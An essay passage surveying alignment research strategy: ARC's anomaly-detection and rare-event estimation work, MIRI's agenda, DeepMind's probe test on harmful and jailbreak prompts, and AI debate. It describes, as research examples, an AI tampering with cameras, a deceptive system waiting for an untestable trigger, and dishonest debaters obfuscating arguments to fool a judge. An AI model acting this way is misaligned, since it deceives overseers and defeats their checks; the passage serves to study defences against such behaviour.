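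One reader who summarised the method for a newsletter objected that people can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. This worry seems to apply to every proposal, so it could rule them all out, leaving the method unable to favour one algorithm over another.

Christiano replied that the worry was only the start of a story. He would ask what kind of model the training produced, why that model behaved well during training, and what later led it to do something disastrous. He might then rule out the story by showing that training would have favoured a different model. But nobody can specify every detail of a possible future, so at some point he has to decide that a story is plausible enough. The reader accepted this but doubted that anyone without Christiano's intuitions could apply the method the same way.

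Two careful researchers could therefore reject different algorithms. Theoretical computer scientists also look for worst cases, but anyone can write down and check theirs, which might be a particular network on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano acknowledged the difference and pointed to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned these stories into precise definitions.

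### The search for explanations

Since then, ARC has focused on explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. A computer could use such an explanation to tell whether a good result came about for a good reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with them, and overseers need to know which.

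*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides ARC's plan into three subproblems: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the explained reason. Finding explanations was the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because ARC had no simple argument that it was possible.

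David Matolcsi worked on the plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) explains that an automated search would build the explanation while the network trains. People wouldn't be able to read the explanation, but other algorithms could use it. The plan relies on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case. It is short and mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC found no simple explanation for it.

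Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains why. But if an explanation may treat some facts as given, it might also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, and a deceptive system could then go undetected. Matolcsi noticed that ARC tended to postpone its hardest questions until it had worked out how to handle such facts, a problem on which it had made little progress. He came to think that the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

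Meanwhile, ARC was testing its ideas on small networks trained for purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Everything about such a network has an explanation in principle, so these tests didn't involve the problem that worried Matolcsi most. In a reply to his post, an ARC researcher argued that facts learned from data would be easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation. On this view, explaining small networks is nearly a prerequisite for the riskier part, so the ratio rule can't justify doing the riskier part first. The researcher still agreed that ARC should do some work on both in parallel.

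Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it roughly zero. He also recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders would ask within minutes what it meant for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he couldn't tell them.

### Counterexamples to the two main uses

ARC planned to use its explanations in two ways, and Matolcsi's later posts describe cases that defeat the simple version of each.

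The first use is to raise an alarm when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a thief attacks the vault with a kind of tiny robot that never appeared in training, and the AI system builds its own robots to defend the diamond. The cameras show the diamond because it is still there, but it is still there for such an unusual reason that the alarm may go off anyway.

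ARC's proposed repair relied on the fact that half-finished tampering usually leaves inconsistent evidence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, one shows the diamond and the other doesn't. An overseer could therefore remove some of the system's planned actions and check whether the predicted pictures still agree. Matolcsi found this clever but saw several problems:

- ARC had no concrete way to do it, and the link to its work on explanations seemed weak.
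- The number of possible sets of actions to remove grows exponentially, though he thought an efficient search might get round this.
- A system that hires people to tamper with the cameras takes one action, and removing it leaves no inconsistency.
- If a thief is trying to hack the cameras and an honest system is protecting them, removing half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed and makes the honest system look guilty.

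ARC also isolated an easier subproblem, which it calls safe distillation. The overseers trust a slow model but not a fast one, and want to predict, without running the slow one, when the two would disagree. This defines precisely when the alarm should go off. Matolcsi's counterexample pairs a fast chess program with an exhaustive search of all possible games. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how to match the parts of one to the parts of the other.

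The other use is to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in tests. If overseers can run only 10,000 trials, they can't distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. An explanation might show that the disaster requires three independent events, whose chances the overseers could then multiply.

A deceptive system could defeat this by waiting for a signal that no test contains. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) gives Christiano's example of a system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular very large number. Nobody can yet compute those factors, so they have almost no chance of appearing in any test distribution, and training against the estimate would have almost no effect. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He also reports that ARC's first method did worse in experiments than importance sampling, a standard technique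 that tests more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, adds that methods that examine the network's internals still did better than random sampling.

### A sharper target and smaller test cases

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling. If the output has variance σ², the average of N random trials has an expected squared error of σ²/N. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an estimator with a short explanation of the network should be able to match that error in about the time N trials take.

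The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but 100 trials all give 1. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because the trials cover only 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. To do better, it needs an explanation, which might also reveal behaviour that no trial has shown.

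ARC's first version of this principle had the kind of flaw Christiano's method is meant to find, because the "explanation" could simply state the right answer. ARC fixed this by requiring a single explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC's plan to build the explanation during training is also meant to address another counterexample. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a finished network in this way, no analysis could find its hidden structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, says ARC hopes to get around this by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears.

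Under the new goal, ARC worked on a series of small problems with clear results. It first estimated how many directions in space lie on the correct side of all of several randomly chosen planes, and found a method that competes with sampling. It then turned to multilayer networks with random weights, using a method that starts with the means, variances and similar statistics of the inputs and works out how each layer changes them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that this method, which never runs the network, is more accurate than sampling for wide networks, both in theory and in practice.

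The method can estimate the probability of rare events much more accurately than sampling. With about as much computation as a million trials, it sometimes estimates a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, whereas a million trials would usually produce no such event. ARC also used the method's estimates to train a network, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

Random networks are the easy case, because nothing has shaped them to behave in any particular way. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. In 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with two layers, of which only the second was trained. The 2026 account describes the state of each part of the programme:

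| Subproblem | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating behaviour without sampling | Better than sampling for several kinds of random network and function |
| Finding the structure that training adds | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world data | Very little concrete work, but now a series of well-defined technical questions |
| Deciding what behaviour to reward | Very little recent work; in the researcher's view, the most neglected part |
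| Detecting good results reached for the wrong reasons | Mostly on hold, with no precise statement of the problem |

The researcher thought that good small examples of learned structure would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as its director in 2026, and this time he gave separate odds for the plan's main assumptions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says it is very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The plan also requires that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, and he gives that less than even odds.

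He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding any strategy with no known failure story, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 10% is for one particular plan, which must also handle real-world data and succeed before AI systems make human researchers unnecessary. He thinks the work is worthwhile despite the low odds because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

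The plan has also become easier to refute. A 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, apparently by Christiano, says that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and treats facts as given only when they come from outside data. For instance, an explanation of a chess program should predict how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing a comparable number of games would. If ARC can't explain such systems, it can no longer attribute the failure to facts learned from data. The reply acknowledges that this makes the agenda more ambitious and moves more of the difficulty to the early steps.

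A plan that is unlikely to succeed takes much less effort to try when failure shows up early. Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months if its plan is going to fail.

One test already available is AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks. As of August 2026, ARC couldn't fully explain even these. Christiano said that fully explaining them would be a huge milestone.

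## The dispute over starting with the hardest part of alignment

Matolcsi and his former colleagues disagreed about whether one plan should start with its riskiest part. Other people have argued over the same advice for AI alignment as a whole. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical research agenda in which solving three subproblems would solve alignment. One subproblem looks manageable, while another looks so hard that it may have no solution. If nobody can solve the hard one, the time spent on the manageable one is lost. The author therefore thinks it is a mistake to work on a subproblem simply because it seems tractable. The temptation is greatest when the work is fun or gives quick feedback.

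The author makes an exception for work on A that is likely to help with C or show whether C can be solved. On a long list of subproblems, it can make sense to start with one whose solution would help with many of the others. The author objects only to choosing A to avoid C.

This is close to the ratio rule, except that the author doesn't consider how long C would take. Under that rule, a slow subproblem can come last even if it is the most likely to fail. The advice works best when researchers can find out fairly quickly that C is hopeless, which may not be possible with a problem they don't know how to begin.

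One reader advised starting with easier problems instead. The reader argued that clearing away the easy parts makes it easier to concentrate on what remains, and that solving an easier version of a hard problem gives researchers tools and intuition for the real one. The author thought the two pieces of advice were compatible.

### Whether alignment is all or nothing

Another reader disagreed more fundamentally. If two subproblems are tractable and nobody knows where to start on the third, this reader would re-examine the goal before attacking the third, and would ask three questions:

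- Is there any reason to expect the whole problem to have a solution?
- Is there a way to get most of the value without solving the hardest part?
- Is it cheap to check whether the promising approaches to the easier parts work in practice?

The reader would start with C only if the whole problem can be solved, most of the value depends on C, and A and B can't be checked with little effort. The reader thought these three conditions almost never hold together. The decision models support asking about each one. If the whole problem has no solution, no order will help. If most of the value is available without C, the project isn't all-needed. If checks on A and B take little effort, the ratio rule may put them before C, as it did with the pilot study.

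The reader's example is an online childcare marketplace. The company wants to direct its marketing at parents or providers, whichever are scarcer in each area (A). It must ensure that every provider has a licence, insurance and a background check (B). It also wants everyone to see accurate availability at all times, even without an internet connection (C). C conflicts with the CAP theorem, a known limit on systems that keep data in several places. When the connection between those places fails, the system can't guarantee both that it will respond and that its data will agree. The reader thought the company should work on A and B and not try to overcome this limit. Serious interruptions are rare, and a calendar that is occasionally out of date is usually good enough.

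The example is a good argument against working on C for long, but not against looking at it early. The founders would learn from an afternoon's reading that C is impossible as stated, and could settle for the weaker version before building anything that relied on the stronger one.

The author replied that a company can make money without fully solving any of these problems. The advice was meant for goals that require solving every part, a condition the author admitted leaving out of the post. The author argued that alignment is such a goal because a system built with 90% of the necessary understanding would still kill everyone.

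For alignment, the reader had suggested that A might be working out what a model has learned about the world, and B a measure of how much an input differs from the model's training data. C would be the principal-agent problem of making sure that someone acting on your behalf acts in your interests. The author objected that C was the whole of alignment, so a list that included it didn't need A or B, and that it would be better to keep splitting large tasks until it was obvious how to do each one. The advice would then help only in choosing which task to split next.

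The reader agreed that a solution to C would be most of a solution to alignment, and saw this as a reason to doubt that one exists. A large part of the world economy goes towards limiting the harm done by agents whom nobody can fully trust, so a solution would be worth trillions of dollars. The reader expected most work on C to produce nothing of value, but was glad for someone to try. Progress on A and B could make up for weaknesses in a partial solution to C, or become part of a plan that didn't need C.

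The author and the reader therefore disagree about whether alignment is an all-needed project and how much A is worth by itself. Suppose A takes 12 months and has a 90% chance of success, while C takes 24 months and has a 10% chance. If A is worthless without C, the ratios are 120 for A and 27 for C, so C comes first. If a solution to A is by itself worth more than about 10.4 months of work, the ratio adjusted for this value puts A first. If a second approach that is as slow and as unlikely to succeed could replace C, the ratio for the pair is 56, so both still come before A. In this example, the reader's case depends mainly on whether partial solutions are useful by themselves.

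The reader thought it was still an open question whether they would be. The answer might depend on whether a single AI system could improve itself until it controlled everything. If one could, a safeguard that sometimes fails would be worth much less.

### Steering or goals first

Someone who believes that every part of alignment must be solved may still have a reason not to start with the hardest. In 2023 Nicholas Kross published a decision tree for choosing whether to work on steering, the ability to point an AI system at a chosen goal at all, or on finding a goal that would be safe to give it. Kross decided to work on goals.

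He assumed that his own effort would change the balance of research between the two, since otherwise his choice wouldn't matter. Bad ideas are dangerous in both areas. He might promote them too confidently, which would waste time at best and contribute to a lethal outcome at worst. The difference appears when the ideas are good. If he solves steering first, there are three ways for things to go well:

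- He or a group he trusts uses the solution for a "pivotal act", an action that decisively reduces the danger from AI, before the solution leaks or someone else discovers it.
- Existing ideas about goals turn out to be good enough, and someone quickly builds a system that uses them.
- He or a group he trusts finds a good goal before the solution to steering leaks or someone else discovers it.

If he solves goals first, he or a trusted group still has to solve steering, but they don't have to do it before the solution to goals leaks, because knowing a good goal doesn't help a careless developer build anything dangerous. A leaked steering method might, because the developer could use it to point a powerful system at a bad goal.

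Kross thought steering was the inherently harder part, which by itself would be a reason to start there. His tree provides another reason, which holds whichever part is likelier to fail. Every good outcome he considers requires steering, but some require no new work on goals.

Kross gave no probabilities, but an example shows how the risk of a leak can outweigh these reasons. Suppose each part takes 24 months, and the chance of success is 20% for steering and 50% for goals. The work takes 28.8 months on average if steering comes first and 36 if goals come first. Now suppose that a solution to steering has a 10% chance of leaking and causing a disaster before anyone has found a good goal. Starting with goals is then better if the disaster would be worse than losing 30 years of work. If the disaster could kill everyone, even a very small chance of a leak would justify starting with goals. In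 this example, a solution to steering alone has negative value, whereas the reader in the LessWrong discussion expected partial solutions to have positive value.

For the same reason, Kross planned to keep private notes on any interesting ideas about steering and probably not publish them quickly. He knew of only one group, Orthogonal, that was working seriously on goals.

He listed several developments that would change his mind. If a global pause really held back the leading AI companies, he would tentatively prioritize steering more because it is harder. If someone clearly solved one part, he would work on the other. If it became possible to greatly improve researchers' abilities, he would stop his other work to improve his own, then reconsider. He would also redraw the tree if he learned an important new fact, and might stop technical research if he found his work was doing serious harm.

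The researcher Nate Soares shared Kross's view of the difficulty. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he wrote that working out how to aim an AI system at all looked harder to him than working out where to aim it. He was pessimistic partly because almost nobody seemed to be working on the technical problems he considered most central.

### How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose its problems

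Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers looked for the central problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler" (MIRI, 2015). For example, they imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and wanting only to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Even without the difficulties of limited computing power and complex human goals, they still didn't know how to write the program.

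Enough computing power would solve some other problems. One example is getting high scores from an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some level of complexity, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard those that didn't match what it had seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and choose the answers with the highest predicted scores, without needing to understand how any hypothesis worked.

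The program in the diamond problem receives no score, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those that form diamond. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. MIRI didn't know how to write such a program, even one too slow to run in practice.

MIRI compared the situation to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that machines couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching through the possible moves. A program that could beat the world champion took another 46 years, and it didn't search every possible game. But MIRI thought someone with only Poe's understanding wouldn't have been ready to start writing such a program.

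MIRI's question works like the earlier ceiling test, in which a team gives a prototype help that the real system won't have. If the problem remains when computing power is unlimited, faster computers alone won't solve it. This assumes that the simplified problem is easier than the real one. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that extra computing power might make the problem harder, because a program that looks far into the future has to evaluate an exponentially growing number of possibilities.

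MIRI narrowed the candidates this question supplied to problems on which mathematical work could begin at once, which ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and which nobody could safely leave to a future AI system. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also required that the work help specifically with building aligned systems, not just more intelligent ones. They left out methods for proving that programs are correct, which they considered crucial, because many people were already working on them. Four of their six topics were about making a system reliably pursue whatever goals it has, because that challenge raised the most questions they could study immediately. MIRI therefore looked for things that nobody could yet do even in principle and chose those on which it could make progress, rather than simply starting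 with the hardest part.

### Arguments against the institute's agenda

According to *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), people must solve these problems before they can build reliably aligned systems that are smarter than humans. Critics doubted this and that MIRI could solve the problems.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found four arguments for the agenda. The most modest is that the research is useful for AI safety, whether or not other work is more important. The others all hold that alignment is hopeless without it:

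- People are too confused about reasoning and agency to align advanced systems, and the research would make them less confused.
- A precise theory of rationality would let people build an advanced system from the ground up and understand how it works.
- An even more powerful theory would let people predict roughly what any AI system will do, however its developers built it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that machine learning research could also reduce the confusion, so MIRI's research might not be the best way to reduce it. Rohin Shah, another researcher, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support several further steps of reasoning. Christiano saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy, in which case no elegant theory would capture them.

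Daniel Dewey, of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would help. Theories of the kind MIRI wanted already existed for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but they didn't seem applicable to real AI systems. Rice and Manheim point out that the work would also be irrelevant if it wasn't finished before someone built advanced AI. Wei Dai, who had worked on related problems in decision theory, suggested that it might do harm by speeding up AI more than safety. He gave this concern, which is much like Kross's fear of a leak, as a reason for stopping his own research.

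### The claim that most plans avoid the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares applied a similar test to other people's plans, asking whether each would help with a difficulty he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to extend rapidly to many new areas, and that its good behaviour in training won't extend with them. He compares this to humans, who evolved to have descendants and then invented birth control.

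Soares criticized ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, among other approaches. Developers might train one AI system to report what another knows. Soares argued that the reporter could stop understanding the other system when that system began to think in new concepts. A reporter that kept up would probably need to be so capable that developers would have the same difficulty keeping it honest. He also saw the plan to divide AI into many narrow services as an attempt to get around the hard part without solving it.

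In a footnote to the post, Soares counted how many approaches addressed the difficulty:

| How the approach relates to the hard part | Number of approaches |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve some of it | About 3, all with MIRI's support |
| Could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1, or 2 including very ambitious work on interpretability |
| Could add a little safety if other research solved the hard part | About 2 |
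| Assumes the hard part away or tries to avoid it | At least 9 |

Soares thought too few people were working on the sharp left turn, but he didn't want everyone to work on it before anything else. He described solving it as necessary but not sufficient, and supported work on other real problems. He didn't expect the existing attempts to succeed, and said he had tried for a few years himself and failed. But he would begin to think the odds might be good if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches. A hundred independent approaches with a 1% chance of success each would give a 63% chance that at least one worked, compared with 4% for four approaches.

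Most of the post consists of imagined conversations with other researchers. Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their plans, and he showed only a few of the conversations to the researchers they portrayed. A later commenter argued that he should have quoted their published work. Another replied that checking so many views carefully would have taken too much time.

Several people whose work Soares discussed responded. Shah agreed that his own plans didn't deal with the sharp left turn, but said this was mainly because he thought it unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right and thought many other possibilities were plausible. If a difficulty has only a 20% chance of being real, a plan that ignores it can still work in the other 80% of cases. Finding out whether the difficulty is real would then be a valuable partial test, but Soares didn't expect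 much more evidence before it was too late.

Christiano agreed that researchers should look for the hardest difficulties, as long as they can describe them concretely, as he tries to do with failure stories. He wasn't yet convinced that the sharp left turn was one of them. He would have been more convinced if people had examined several plausible approaches, seen why each failed, and then recognised the sharp left turn as the common cause. John Wentworth, whose approach Soares had praised for attacking the real problem, objected that Christiano's method can't work if the hardest part is making the problem concrete. Another commenter saw the opposite risk, that someone could spend unlimited time trying to make a nonexistent problem concrete.

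### The institute's change of strategy

MIRI grew less hopeful about its own approach. The theoretical research it supported had been a main focus from 2013, but Soares thought this work would take about a century at the rate of the previous decade. In 2016, half of the research team started work on a separate machine learning agenda (MIRI, 2016). From 2017 to 2020, MIRI concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed".

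In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that several technical programmes were continuing. Answering a question from Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team said the institute was doing much less alignment research than before. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research.

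This history is weak evidence about whether to start with the hardest part. Soares was referring to the engineering work, not the earlier theoretical agenda, when he described an effort as largely a failure in 2020, and nobody had shown that the theoretical problems were unsolvable. MIRI lost hope mainly because progress was slow compared with the time it thought was left. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in nine years. The ratio rule doesn't include such a deadline. A problem that would take a century may not be worth starting, even if everything depends on it, unless something else provides more time.

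An international halt could provide that time, so MIRI's new strategy puts policy first. For much the same reason, Kross would give more priority to steering if there were a pause. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also think people should first find ways to increase human intelligence, then leave alignment to the people made smarter.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards would influence regulators and AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the announcement thought the problem might still be solvable within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their failures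 may therefore have had a common cause, and if so, they are weak evidence about how well an approach based on different assumptions would work.

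## Experiments that tested whether an alignment approach was worth continuing

MIRI judged its research mainly by the pace of progress, but other alignment researchers have tested an assumption that their own approach depended on. Such a test saves the most work when done early. Its value also depends on whether a failure would count against the whole approach or only one version of it, and on whether the researchers decided beforehand what result would make them stop.

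### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item, known as a latent, corresponds to a concept that people can recognise. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and much of the field had put a lot of their effort into this method. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so the team couldn't check directly whether the latents matched them.

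Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team looked for an indirect check. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. In March 2025 they reported a test on one practical task, recognising when a user is asking for something harmful. They chose it because they could measure success objectively, people outside interpretability cared about it, and they thought the autoencoders' latents might have an advantage.

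The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the model's activity. A probe that uses all the activity can learn accidental features of its training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and held back another 1,014 of the same kind. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included different jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

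The team scored each probe by how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

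The team also helped locate the problem by training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. With the original autoencoders, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by almost 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders were apparently discarding some of the information the task required.

The team also tried to avoid judging the method by a poor version. It had trained its original autoencoders without real chat conversations, so it trained new ones on chats and adjusted the old ones in several ways. These changes closed only about half the gap. The test therefore covered several versions of the method, but only on one model and one task.

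The latents did help find faults in the data. One was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison slightly understates what the latents contributed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods detected such faults about as well.

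### The decision to reduce the work

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and keep the existing ones as a tool. Smith and colleagues called the probe results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups' recent disappointing results on probing, making models forget things and steering their behaviour also influenced the decision. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow or artificial settings.

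Several failures can justify a decision that one failure can't. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being a major advance. A major advance would still fail to beat the simple alternative on half of all tasks, while a method that isn't one would fail on 95% of them. One failure lowers the chance that the method is a major advance from 50% to 34%, and four independent failures lower it to 7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues also studied probing, but their work was not fully independent of the DeepMind project, because two of them, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, took part in both. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that their results became "substantially more negative" than in an earlier post, and that probes based on latents didn't consistently beat the alternatives even in difficult conditions.

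In hindsight, Smith and colleagues, who ran the test, were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should win on this task. The test was a poor choice if harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, but better training could help if the concepts are simple and the autoencoders learned them badly. The team found it extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. They said they might return to the work if others made significant progress on the main flaws, or if they found an important and tractable direction.

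The team had defined success as the latents beating the simple method, or coming close while working in a clearly different way. They reported no rule for failure, and treated a bad result partly as a benchmark for future autoencoders. The test also came late. It needed only a trained autoencoder and some labelled prompts, so the team could probably have run a rough version before investing so heavily.

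### Choosing projects by what can be measured now

The team later made this kind of test a routine part of its work. Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that over the past year the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now worked on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measured its progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

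Under this policy, researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but should then check their findings on a proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing a new method only when those have failed. This fits the ratio rule for alternative approaches, since a method that takes an hour to try can come first even if it will probably fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated. Adjusting the model's internal activity in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

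A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint about the proxy tasks. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than simpler methods, so researchers continue the work that beats those methods on a metric, whether or not it has helped anyone understand the model.

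Both objections are that a proxy task can lead researchers to wrongly reject a line of research whose benefits would have appeared only years later. That risk is serious if everyone uses the same tasks to decide what to drop, but smaller if a single team leaves a crowded area, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much into sparse autoencoders.

### The flaw that neither debater could find

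The damaging test of AI safety via debate came much earlier. In this approach, one of two AI debaters supports an answer with a few smaller claims, the debate continues on one of them, and this repeats until a claim is simple enough for the human judge to check. Researchers hoped this would let people supervise decisions whose full justification was far too long for them to read.

Early theoretical results supported this hope, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported experiments from around 2020 in which people served as both debaters and judges, and the debates were about physics problems. The judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't work out the answers themselves.

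Dishonest debaters found one trick after another, and the researchers changed the rules each time. When debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers made them state separate claims. Debaters also made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To stop this, the researchers let an opponent question a speaker's teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

The researchers then found a trick they couldn't prevent. A debater with a false answer chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts both that claim and that the answer follows from it. At least one of these statements must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debater can then defend each statement in the same way, splitting it into two more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small statements, and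 perhaps only one is false. A judge who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

For example, a quick test can prove that a large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody can do that if the number is large enough.

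This obfuscated arguments problem threatened the whole approach because a correct argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere. The judge can't tell the honest argument from the dishonest one by checking a few steps, since almost all the steps in the dishonest one are right too. If the judge had time to check every step, the debaters could write out their arguments in full instead of debating. Debate would still help with arguments that are short enough, or that remain sound despite a few errors, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified with such arguments.

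Researchers had raised the possibility in theory several years before, and the experiments showed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the group studied. The explanation also applied well beyond the rules being tested. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said that iterated amplification, which divides questions into smaller ones, has an equivalent problem when the model can't answer some of the smaller questions. This comes close to Steinhardt's standard for ruling out a family of approaches, although Barnes and Christiano hadn't proved that the problem was impossible to fix.

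The researchers running the debate experiments concluded that more human debates were probably not the best way to make progress, and recommended theory or experiments on AI systems instead. They were already considering ways to trust what a model learns from data without debating each case, including the idea behind imitative generalization. They had not said beforehand what result would end the human experiments, but they clearly required the rules to favour the correct answer whenever a model can find it efficiently, and the rules failed this requirement because of obfuscated arguments.

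### A repair with conditions

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a new kind of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She is rewarded according to the size of Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

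Suppose Alice makes five claims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each an 80% chance of being true, and Alice can't profit from this because she doesn't know which claim is false either. But if her argument is correct and she understands it, she can show that his doubts are too large.

The main theorem shows that if Alice's argument is sound and meets two conditions, she can earn at least a known average reward whatever Bob does. It also shows that if she is dishonest, there is always a Bob who can use a limited amount of extra computing power to hold her reward to little more than the known reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If training reaches an equilibrium of this game and the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice almost always answers correctly.

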